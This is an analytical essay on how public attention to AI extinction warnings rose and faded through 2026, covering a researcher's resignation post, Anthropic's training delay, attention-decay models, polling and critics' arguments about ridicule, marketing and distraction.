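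Supporters of regulation also have reason to worry about the details. The LessWrong user ethanelasky, who had attended a policy conference in Washington, reported that some drafts would have government-licensed organisations check AI companies' work. He had heard of conditions that would require these organisations to be for-profit or bar them from hiring people who had recently left an AI company. That could exclude METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Few voters follow such clauses, so lobbyists on either side could still change them easily.

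### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

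Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Coxon had accused the company of racing less than three months earlier, but by the time he resigned, Anthropic had already said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted, and its co-founders had signed the July letter on pacing. His resignation and the public statements by Hubinger and others may have strengthened the case for a delay inside the company, though nothing Amodei said confirms this.

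The decision is some evidence against the bleakest reading of Coxon's argument, that no company can slow down alone, but it is not strong evidence because the slowdown is so small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at its competitors continue in the meantime.

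In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban on superintelligence, Newsweek reported. His bill has not become law, and it will have to be reintroduced when the new Congress convenes in January.

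## How fast attention fell after each peak, and what stayed

When the new Congress convenes in January 2027, almost four months will have passed since Jacob Coxon's post. How much public pressure lawmakers still feel will depend on how quickly attention fell during the autumn and the level at which it settled. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to measure either properly for any of the five peaks since 2022. There is much better evidence on public opinion, which has not risen and fallen with the news.

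### Estimating a half-life

Researchers often divide attention into a baseline and an excess above it, and assume that the excess shrinks by the same proportion every day. If P is attention at the peak, B is the baseline and h is the half-life in days, then attention t days after the peak is

A(t) = B + (P − B) × 2^(−t/h)

Rearranging this gives the half-life from one later reading:

h = t ÷ log₂[(P − B) ÷ (A(t) − B)]

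In an invented example, a search index with a baseline of 10 peaks at 100 and falls to 32.5 two weeks later. The excess over baseline drops from 90 to 22.5, a quarter of its original size. It has halved twice in 14 days, so its half-life is 7 days.

The estimated half-life depends heavily on the baseline. If the event raised the baseline to 20, the excess fell from 80 to 12.5 between the same two readings, and the half-life is about 5 days. The table repeats the calculation for other baselines.

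| Assumed baseline | Excess at the peak | Excess after 14 days | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 32.5 | 8.6 days |
| 10 | 90 | 22.5 | 7.0 days |
| 20 | 80 | 12.5 | 5.2 days |
| 30 | 70 | 2.5 | 2.9 days |

For the same readings, a peak seems to fade faster if more of the attention lasts. Measuring against the baseline from before the peak therefore overestimates the half-life and misses the lasting gain. In the first weeks after a peak, the new baseline is a guess because attention has not yet settled.

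The formula also gives a rough forecast for January. If attention to Coxon's warning had a half-life of a week, almost none of the excess will be left by then. Even with a half-life of a month, only about 7 per cent will remain. Unless something new happens, attention when the next Congress begins will be close to whatever the baseline is after the autumn.

### Studies of collective attention

The simple formula has some support from *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* (2020), which fits a decaying exponential plus a constant to the average time that hashtags spent on the platform's hot search list early in the COVID-19 pandemic. At the fitted rate, the excess over the constant halved about every two days. The fit works only until 18 February 2020, when hashtags about improvements in the situation began to appear and the decline slowed. New events can change the curve,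 which is a serious problem for a subject like AI.

Candia and colleagues found in 2019 that two exponentials, one fast and one slow, fit the decline of attention over longer periods better than one. According to *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022), they used citations of papers and patents as well as online attention to songs, films and biographies on Wikipedia. The fast part is communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking to each other, and the slow part is cultural memory, which survives in records and institutions.

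*The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) sets out the mechanism. People forget communicative memory at a rate p, but some of it passes into cultural memory at a rate r, and people forget cultural memory at a slower rate q. If u is communicative memory and v is cultural memory, then

du/dt = −(p + r)u and dv/dt = ru − qv

In the model used by Candia and colleagues, total attention is the sum of short-lived attention (u) and lasting attention (v). The rate r at which u turns into v matters most to advocates because it determines how much of a burst lasts. A safety institute that keeps publishing test results probably helps, because it gives journalists a reason to return to the subject. Downs made a similar point about agencies that outlive the alarm that led to their creation. But Candia and colleagues measured attention year by year, so their rates are of little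 use for describing the first few weeks of a news story.

The best evidence on the weeks after a peak concerns the deaths of public figures. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averages 2,362 series of mentions over the 400 days after a death. The initial burst of mentions fell below the constant baseline after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. After about a month, the burst made up a quarter of total attention.

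The burst had no fixed half-life because it followed a power law, t^(−1.34) in the news. On this curve, excess attention halves between day 1 and day 1.7, but what remains on day 10 takes until about day 17 to halve. A half-life calculated from the first few days would be too short for the weeks that follow. A death is also a fairly simple case because little happens afterwards, whereas a warning about AI may lead to replies, hearings and further warnings.

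*Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter* (2011) sorts popular hashtags into four types by how attention to them builds and fades. Some build up before the peak, some appear suddenly and fade gradually, some build up and fade gradually, and some come and go within a day. The 2025 bestseller, with its months of preorders, resembles the first type, and Coxon's post looks more like the second.

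Peaks may also be getting shorter. *Accelerating Dynamics of Collective Attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) found that hashtags stayed in Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. If this trend continued, a warning in 2026 would fade faster than the same warning in 2023, but nobody has checked this for AI.

### The five peaks

**ChatGPT, November 2022.** Ryazanov and colleagues' article counts stop six months after the launch, too early to measure any fall in attention. Later peaks in coverage of extinction came on top of the much larger volume of AI news that ChatGPT had brought.

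Google searches about existential risk rose around the open letters of spring 2023 and had dropped back towards their earlier average by late 2023. No one has published a half-life for this decline, and one would be hard to interpret because the four warnings came too close together for attention to fade between them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. This may understate the interest, since someone who had just heard about Geoffrey Hinton would probably have searched for his name instead.

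The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 is the only peak for which even a rough estimate of how fast attention fell is possible. Brown reported that the media focus had largely died down by 30 November, 13 days after Sam Altman's dismissal. If that means at least three-quarters of the excess coverage had gone, its half-life was at most six and a half days, or at most four and a half counting from Altman's return on 21 November. These figures rest on one person's impression, and they describe coverage of OpenAI rather than of extinction risk.

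The only regular data on attention to the September 2025 bestseller is its weekly sales ranking, and the preorder campaign made that ranking fall unusually steeply. Reviews and best-of-the-year lists kept appearing for months, so attention probably declined much more slowly than the ranking.

**Jacob Coxon's post, September 2026.** The published figures are running totals of views, which can't fall, but the post's total was already growing more slowly by the third day. The wider story did not slow down. Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed its direction, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sanders and Casar released their bill on 23 September. Anyone measuring the decline would have to decide whether these events belong to the same peak.

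Wikipedia's daily page views could fill much of this gap, because they are public and the records begin before ChatGPT's release. An analyst could add up the views of the article on existential risk from AI and the articles on the people who issued each warning, then fit the same formula to all five peaks.

### Did the baseline rise?

Media attention to AI in general clearly stayed above its earlier level, at least after ChatGPT's launch. For extinction risk, the only comparison is indirect. Nerlich's search implies fewer than two articles a week on AI and existential risk before the launch, while Allaham and colleagues' data imply six or seven a week between January 2022 and October 2024.

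The two counts used different methods and databases, and the later one includes the peaks of 2023 and the months before ChatGPT. A difference of at least threefold still makes a higher baseline likely, but it doesn't show which peak raised the baseline, or whether the book and Coxon's post have raised it further.

Public concern about AI as a whole rose in a clearer step. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then jumped to 52 per cent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent in every survey since, the latest in June 2026. These surveys measure concern, not attention, but almost none of the increase has gone away, so it has no measurable half-life.

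The question is about daily life, so the answers probably reflect jobs and scams more than extinction. The increase also came in the year when people first used chatbots and first heard about the open letters, so a yearly survey can't separate those causes.

### The repeated question on extinction

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter made the news, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov has used the same wording several times since, usually with 1,000 to 2,000 people.

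| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned | What was in the news |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Pause letter |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | OpenAI board crisis |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | No peak |
| March 2025 | 37% | No peak |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | No peak; Senate dispute over state AI laws |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | Backlash against data centres |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023), the 2024 figure from MarketingProfs, the two 2025 figures from YouGov, and the last from YouGov (2026).

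Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after the pause letter, then almost fully recovered by April 2026. The fall looks like a slower version of the decline in attention, but the timing of the recovery doesn't match the news. Most of the recovery, six points, came between March and June 2025, before the bestseller and more than a year before Coxon's post. With samples of about 1,100, a change of that size is only just larger than chance could easily produce. The nine-point rise from late 2024 to April 2026 is less likely to be chance.

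General dislike of AI explains the recovery better. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, while worry about extinction was also rising. People who have come to dislike AI for other reasons may be more willing to agree that it could end humanity. Lichtenberg made a similar argument about data centres and Coxon's post.

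The question's position could also have affected the answers. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions. In April 2026 it came after 29 other published questions about AI, and the one just before it asked whether people trusted AI or military leaders more to decide on deadly force. That could have put respondents in a gloomier mood.

Concern about AI ending humanity was almost politically neutral after the open letters, but it has since risen among liberals and stayed about level among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent now. One possible reason is that the Republican president favours the industry. Another YouGov poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are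 rising quickly* (2026), found a similar gap on AI's risks in general. Between 18 and 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called them very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

### Polls with different wording

Headlines in the autumn of 2026 reported much higher figures than YouGov found with its repeated question, and combining them could give the impression of a dramatic rise.

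| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Public First for POLITICO, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

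The wording accounts for at least part of these differences, since something that "could potentially threaten" survival is much easier to worry about than something that "will" end the human race.

The results of the October 2025 survey have circulated widely. The original tables (YouGov, 2025) show that, of 1,770 adults questioned between 23 and 27 October, 20 per cent thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity "at some point in the future" and 34 per cent thought it somewhat likely, a total of 53 per cent after rounding. The tables show no "not sure" answer to this question, whereas 18 per cent chose that answer in YouGov's April 2026 survey. Leaving those people out raises the April figure from 45 to 55 per cent, which is fairly close to the October result. The October survey, taken a month after the book came out, therefore gives no sign of a jump.

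Other answers in the same survey suggest that many people held these views loosely. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These answers are hard to reconcile, but at least 24 per cent of people must have given both.

The POLITICO poll surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's post. According to SmarterArticles, 17 per cent thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted all three groups as afraid. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was closer to what people had said, since someone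 can see a moderate risk without being very afraid of it. SmarterArticles also writes that the September warnings "did move the numbers", but showing that would require an earlier poll that asked the same question.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one comparison of opinion before and after the September peak. Fifty-three per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from its March poll. Coxon's writing, viewed a hundred million times, apparently made little difference to that opinion, but it was not about AI's effect on day-to-day life.

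### What one news item can do

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of extinction risk, tested whether individual news items changed people's minds, which polls can't show. It recruited 350 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and gave each of seven groups of 50 one news item to read or watch. Before and after seeing it, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the probability of extinction, and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

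Every item had an effect. After reading *The Economist*'s article, 52 per cent of participants showed greater awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction. The figure was 48 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article and for interviews on CNN and CNBC, and about 30 per cent for two Fox News items. Yudkowsky's article raised participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, most for *The Economist* and CNN and least for Fox News.

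The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade more people. That is plausible, but the groups are too small to rank the items closely. The gap between 52 and 48 per cent is two people. The items also differed in length, format and argument, and no group read something unrelated for comparison. Participants answered the same question twice within minutes, with an article about AI in between, so they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see.

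The biggest limitation for judging attention cycles is that the Observatory measured everything at once and never contacted the participants again, so its experiment can't estimate how quickly a change of opinion fades. The Observatory recommended follow-up studies over a longer period.

The Observatory also compared its participants' first answers with those from a similar test in December 2022. The share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any news item rose from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent. The Observatory calls this growth of 178 per cent, but the rise is 78 per cent, since the new figure is 178 per cent of the old one. That is still a large change in four months, and it is some of the best evidence that the early coverage reached people. But nearly nine in ten still didn't mention AI without prompting.

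### Belief and priority

Many people agree that AI could end humanity when a pollster asks, but few raise it themselves or put it near the top of their worries. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic.

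Extinction also ranked last among the dangers of AI in YouGov's April 2026 survey. Only 18 per cent were very concerned about the end of the human race, while the figures for the 15 other harms ranged from 37 per cent for the reinforcement of societal biases to 63 per cent for deepfakes. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Worry about jobs has also grown quickly, with the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rising from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

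Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that advocates should stop leading with extinction. They cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They also cite a separate study that tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

The test covered 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. With this method, called maximum difference scaling, people can't call everything important. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst overall. It ranked last or second to last for most groups, but fourth among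 people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things unconnected to their own experience. These are reasonable guesses, but the test measured which messages people preferred, not why they preferred them.

The ranking also doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". A ranking shows only that other messages did better. The message in last place might still move some people to act, and nobody checked whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and the choice of examples clearly matters, since a single badly received message pulled down the whole mental health theme. The three organisations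 behind the paper include the Seismic Foundation, which ran the five-country survey, and a communications agency, so the paper is also partly a campaign proposal.

Coxon's post, which was mainly about superintelligence and human survival, came ten months later and reached more people than any earlier warning. Its reach is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply turn away from the subject, but it doesn't contradict the narrower claim about mobilisation, because viewing a post requires much less than joining a campaign.

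SmarterArticles argues that nothing happened after the September warnings. Its main evidence is that AI was missing from the 16 worries in a Gallup survey, and that only about 300 people joined a London march that its organisers called the largest protest about AI safety. But the survey dates from March 2026 and the protest from February, so neither can show how people responded in September. Gallup also chose the list of worries itself. The messages that ControlAI helped voters send to Congress suggest that a minority does act, though advocates had made it easy for them.

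Americans broadly support AI safety rules even though they give the issue low priority. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Politicians have little to fear from the public if they vote for such rules, or if they ignore them as long as voters care more about something else.

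That could change suddenly. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. Another participant compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans politically until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

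## Mocking and dismissive coverage and its effect on advocates

Two days after Jacob Coxon's post, Gizmodo mocked him in the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026). The article itself was friendlier. It repeated his point that he had no Anthropic shares to profit from, defending him against the accusation that he was drumming up business.

Some critics ridicule people who warn about extinction from AI, often as "doomers". Others call the warnings marketing, attribute them to a well-funded movement, or say they distract from harm AI already does. These accusations need separate answers, because a warning can be sincere and still distract people from other problems, and a paid campaigner can still be right.

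### Ridicule

Mocking coverage usually borrows from films or religion. Price (2024) recalls in *Big bang, low bar* that *The Washington Post* quoted critics in July 2023 who thought the warnings sounded "closer to a religion than research". In *The Birth of a Panic* (September 2026), Thorne wrote that Coxon "flounced from his job" because he was "afeared" of the monster he had been helping to build.

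The jokes reflect a reasonable argument that people who keep predicting disaster no longer deserve to be believed. Techdirt's *2024*, a critical review of that year's debate, cites a proposal by the Center for AI Safety to ban open-source models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. Meta's Llama 2 had already passed that threshold, and the article finds the proposal even more ridiculous in hindsight. The AI expert Gary Marcus, who shares some of the advocates' worries, also warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the public may stop listening before truly general AI arrives, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

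A threshold is a precaution, so it may have been reasonable even if no disaster occurred above it. But each precaution that turns out to be unnecessary makes it harder to win support for the next one.

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, offers the fullest reply. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, a risk of about one in ten million per flight. Price treats that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, above 10 per cent, is about a million times higher, though the comparison is loose because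 one figure is per flight and the other per decade.

A sceptic could object that Hubinger's figure is a guess. Price answers that decisions about new risks always rest on rough expert judgement. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. A sceptic could also object that if tiny probabilities count, a sufficiently frightening story could block almost anything. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. That is true, but they come from the people whose judgement is in dispute. Price shows that laughing is an inadequate response to warnings from leading scientists, but not how likely extinction is or what governments should do about it.

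### Marketing

A company that says its product could destroy humanity is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. *Nature* made this point in a June 2023 editorial, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. After Coxon's post, Serazio (2026) raised the point again in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, noting that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

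Serazio, who studies media and culture, argues that warnings about AI can help to sell it, "intentional or not", even when the risks are real and the warnings sincere. This argument is more persuasive than the claim that the warnings are a deliberate stunt, but it is very hard to disprove, because any statement that AI is powerful, even a call to ban it, counts as advertising.

Coxon expected the accusation and wrote in the post that it was "not a marketing stunt". Advocates can also point to people with nothing to sell, such as the academics who signed the 2023 extinction statement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both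 the investment and the fear. They are not disinterested, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but they are right that ChatGPT came first.

The science writer Philip Ball is more interested in who gets to be an expert than in sales. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate, though he also notes that warnings about AI are much older than Coxon's post. His complaint about expertise is fair, because knowing how to train a model helps someone judge what it might soon be able to do but is not much help in predicting how governments and the public would respond.

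### An organised movement

Some critics suspect that outsiders planned the alarm. In 2023, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* described some advocates as people "whose AI panic is their product", and gave effective altruist institutes as the main example. In 2026, Elon Musk called Coxon's resignation a "psy-op", and Thorne asked whether somebody had orchestrated it.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on building artificial general intelligence, accepts that Coxon is sincere but disputes the usual story of a programmer who became alarmed by his work. According to Goertzel, Coxon was concerned about AI before he joined a leading company. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that has reportedly taken effective altruist money. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from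 the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's biggest donor. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip", because the detailed records no longer seem to be public.

In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, Smith (2026) used a report by the media company Pirate Wires to argue that Coxon had misled the public. According to a summary copied to the conservative forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*), a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, timed to overlap with his resignation.

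These claims rest on unnamed sources. If the first claim is true, Coxon's statement that he was not working with outside organisations was misleading, although anyone whose post reaches a hundred million people might need help handling the calls that follow. The second claim would matter more, because it would mean that other advocates knew in advance what was going to happen. Neither claim would make his description of the companies less accurate, and Hubinger and other current employees confirmed that description.

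Some critics also describe the movement as a sect. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay by Ian Duncan, traces warnings about AI extinction risk to the rationalists, an internet subculture formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. It describes a ceremony about human extinction in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people listened to a 28-member choir while the lights went out one by one. Many in the audience worked for organisations trying to build AI or contain it. The essay also links the subculture to a violent splinter group and at least six killings, but these are very weak evidence of what other rationalists believe.

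Duncan's better argument is about conflicts of interest. He writes that the people who build advanced AI and the people who judge its safety belong to the same small circle of friends and colleagues, so the public needs compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside oversight. These measures would be useful even if every warning were correct. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* similarly asks journalists to report who funds a warning and which ideas shaped it. For instance, the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

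Advocates can reply that the same questions apply to their opponents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political spending groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump also use the label "doomers". The movement's funding also cannot explain why Hinton, who spent a decade at Google, came to share the worry. The funding theory is hard to reconcile with the marketing theory, since AI companies would be paying both to spread the fear and to fight it. Goertzel does link the two by pointing out that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

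### Distraction from present harms

Many critics in AI ethics think the warnings do damage even when they are sincere. Swoboda and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, who in June 2023 called the talk of extinction a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted more attention to misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe. In 2026, Marcus wrote that melodrama "sucks away attention" from cybercrime and pornographic deepfakes.

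The best argument for this view is that officials and legislators have limited time. A minister who spends a month on a summit about rogue AI has a month less to deal with hiring software that discriminates against applicants. Price answers that governments should deal with both, partly because early decisions about AI will limit later choices. That is good advice in principle, but a busy government may not follow it.

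Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms assume that it increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and draws companies' statements and politicians' bills towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues show that these critics would have to prove that each of these things is happening, that the talk is causing it, and that efforts to address present harms suffer as a result. Most critics have asserted all of this without testing any of it.

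### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk change what people worry about. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific: 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody took part twice. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw five with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risk, present harms or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

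Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause for how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the catastrophic headlines in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value shows how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

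| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
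| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Even people who had just read five alarming headlines thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and thought those harms were more likely.

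In the second study, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, the only result that points towards distraction. It just missed significance after the correction. The third study found a small difference in the opposite direction. Judging by their P values, the two estimates are about equally precise, so the later one doesn't simply overrule the earlier one. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on impact mixed and conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction. That summary is fair, and more careful than their title.

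The design also makes distraction harder to detect, because people could give every danger a high rating, while a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time among them. The experiments measured reactions to one short set of headlines, but the critics worry about months of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

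### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

Public data provide a rougher test, but one more closely tied to institutions. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who openly sympathized with people worried about extinction compiled some of this data.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and for most of the critics' organisations were at least as common during and after the warnings of spring 2023 as before. To separate the effect of the warnings from the general boom in AI, the researcher fitted a simple model to search data from January 2022 onwards. It assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that drives interest in both extinction and present harms. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches about AI ethics. It also went with rises of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice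 League, which campaigns against biased software, and 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The model's main assumption is almost certainly wrong, as the researcher admitted. A Senate hearing, for example, could prompt searches on both subjects at once. Copyright is also a poor test because most searches about it have nothing to do with AI. Bender's gain is easier to believe, since reporters covering a warning often call a prominent critic for the other side. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around that time. But more attention to a critic doesn't necessarily mean more attention to the harms they are concerned about.

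Grants also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the August grant may partly reflect decisions made before the warnings.

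Governments varied in how much attention they gave to present harms. President Biden's executive order covered them as well as the most powerful models, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. At the Bletchley Park summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered issues such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other national and international bodies were already handling those issues.

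None of this shows what governments would have done without the warnings. A regulator might have hired more specialists in discrimination, or a committee might have finished a privacy bill, and neither search data nor an online experiment could reveal that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether the warnings diverted funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Britain's AI Security Institute, which stopped working on bias in 2025, looks like an example, though it is unclear how much the earlier talk of extinction contributed to that decision.

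### Silence among sympathisers

Nobody seems to have measured how dismissive coverage affects advocates. The only evidence is interviews, anecdotes and advocates' own accounts, and some of it comes from people with a reason to present themselves as misunderstood.

Advocates have long believed that many people privately agree with them but are afraid to say so. The Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement partly to make the subject easier to raise, and Soares hoped the 2025 book would do the same. While seeking endorsements, MIRI showed advance copies to members of Congress, officials and their staff. MIRI says many of them declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

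Fear of ridicule could explain this, but politicians avoid public comment for many other reasons, and private praise carries little risk. The retired general Jack Shanahan publicly endorsed the book while saying he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction, though he allowed that his scepticism might be a failure of imagination.

Advocates describe a process that political scientists call a "spiral of silence". Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet, which makes it look even less popular. Testing this for AI would require comparing what the same scientists or officials say anonymously and in public. Hoes and Gilardi cite half of that comparison, a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Researchers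 who hold that view but never mention it may fear mockery, or they may not see campaigning as their job.

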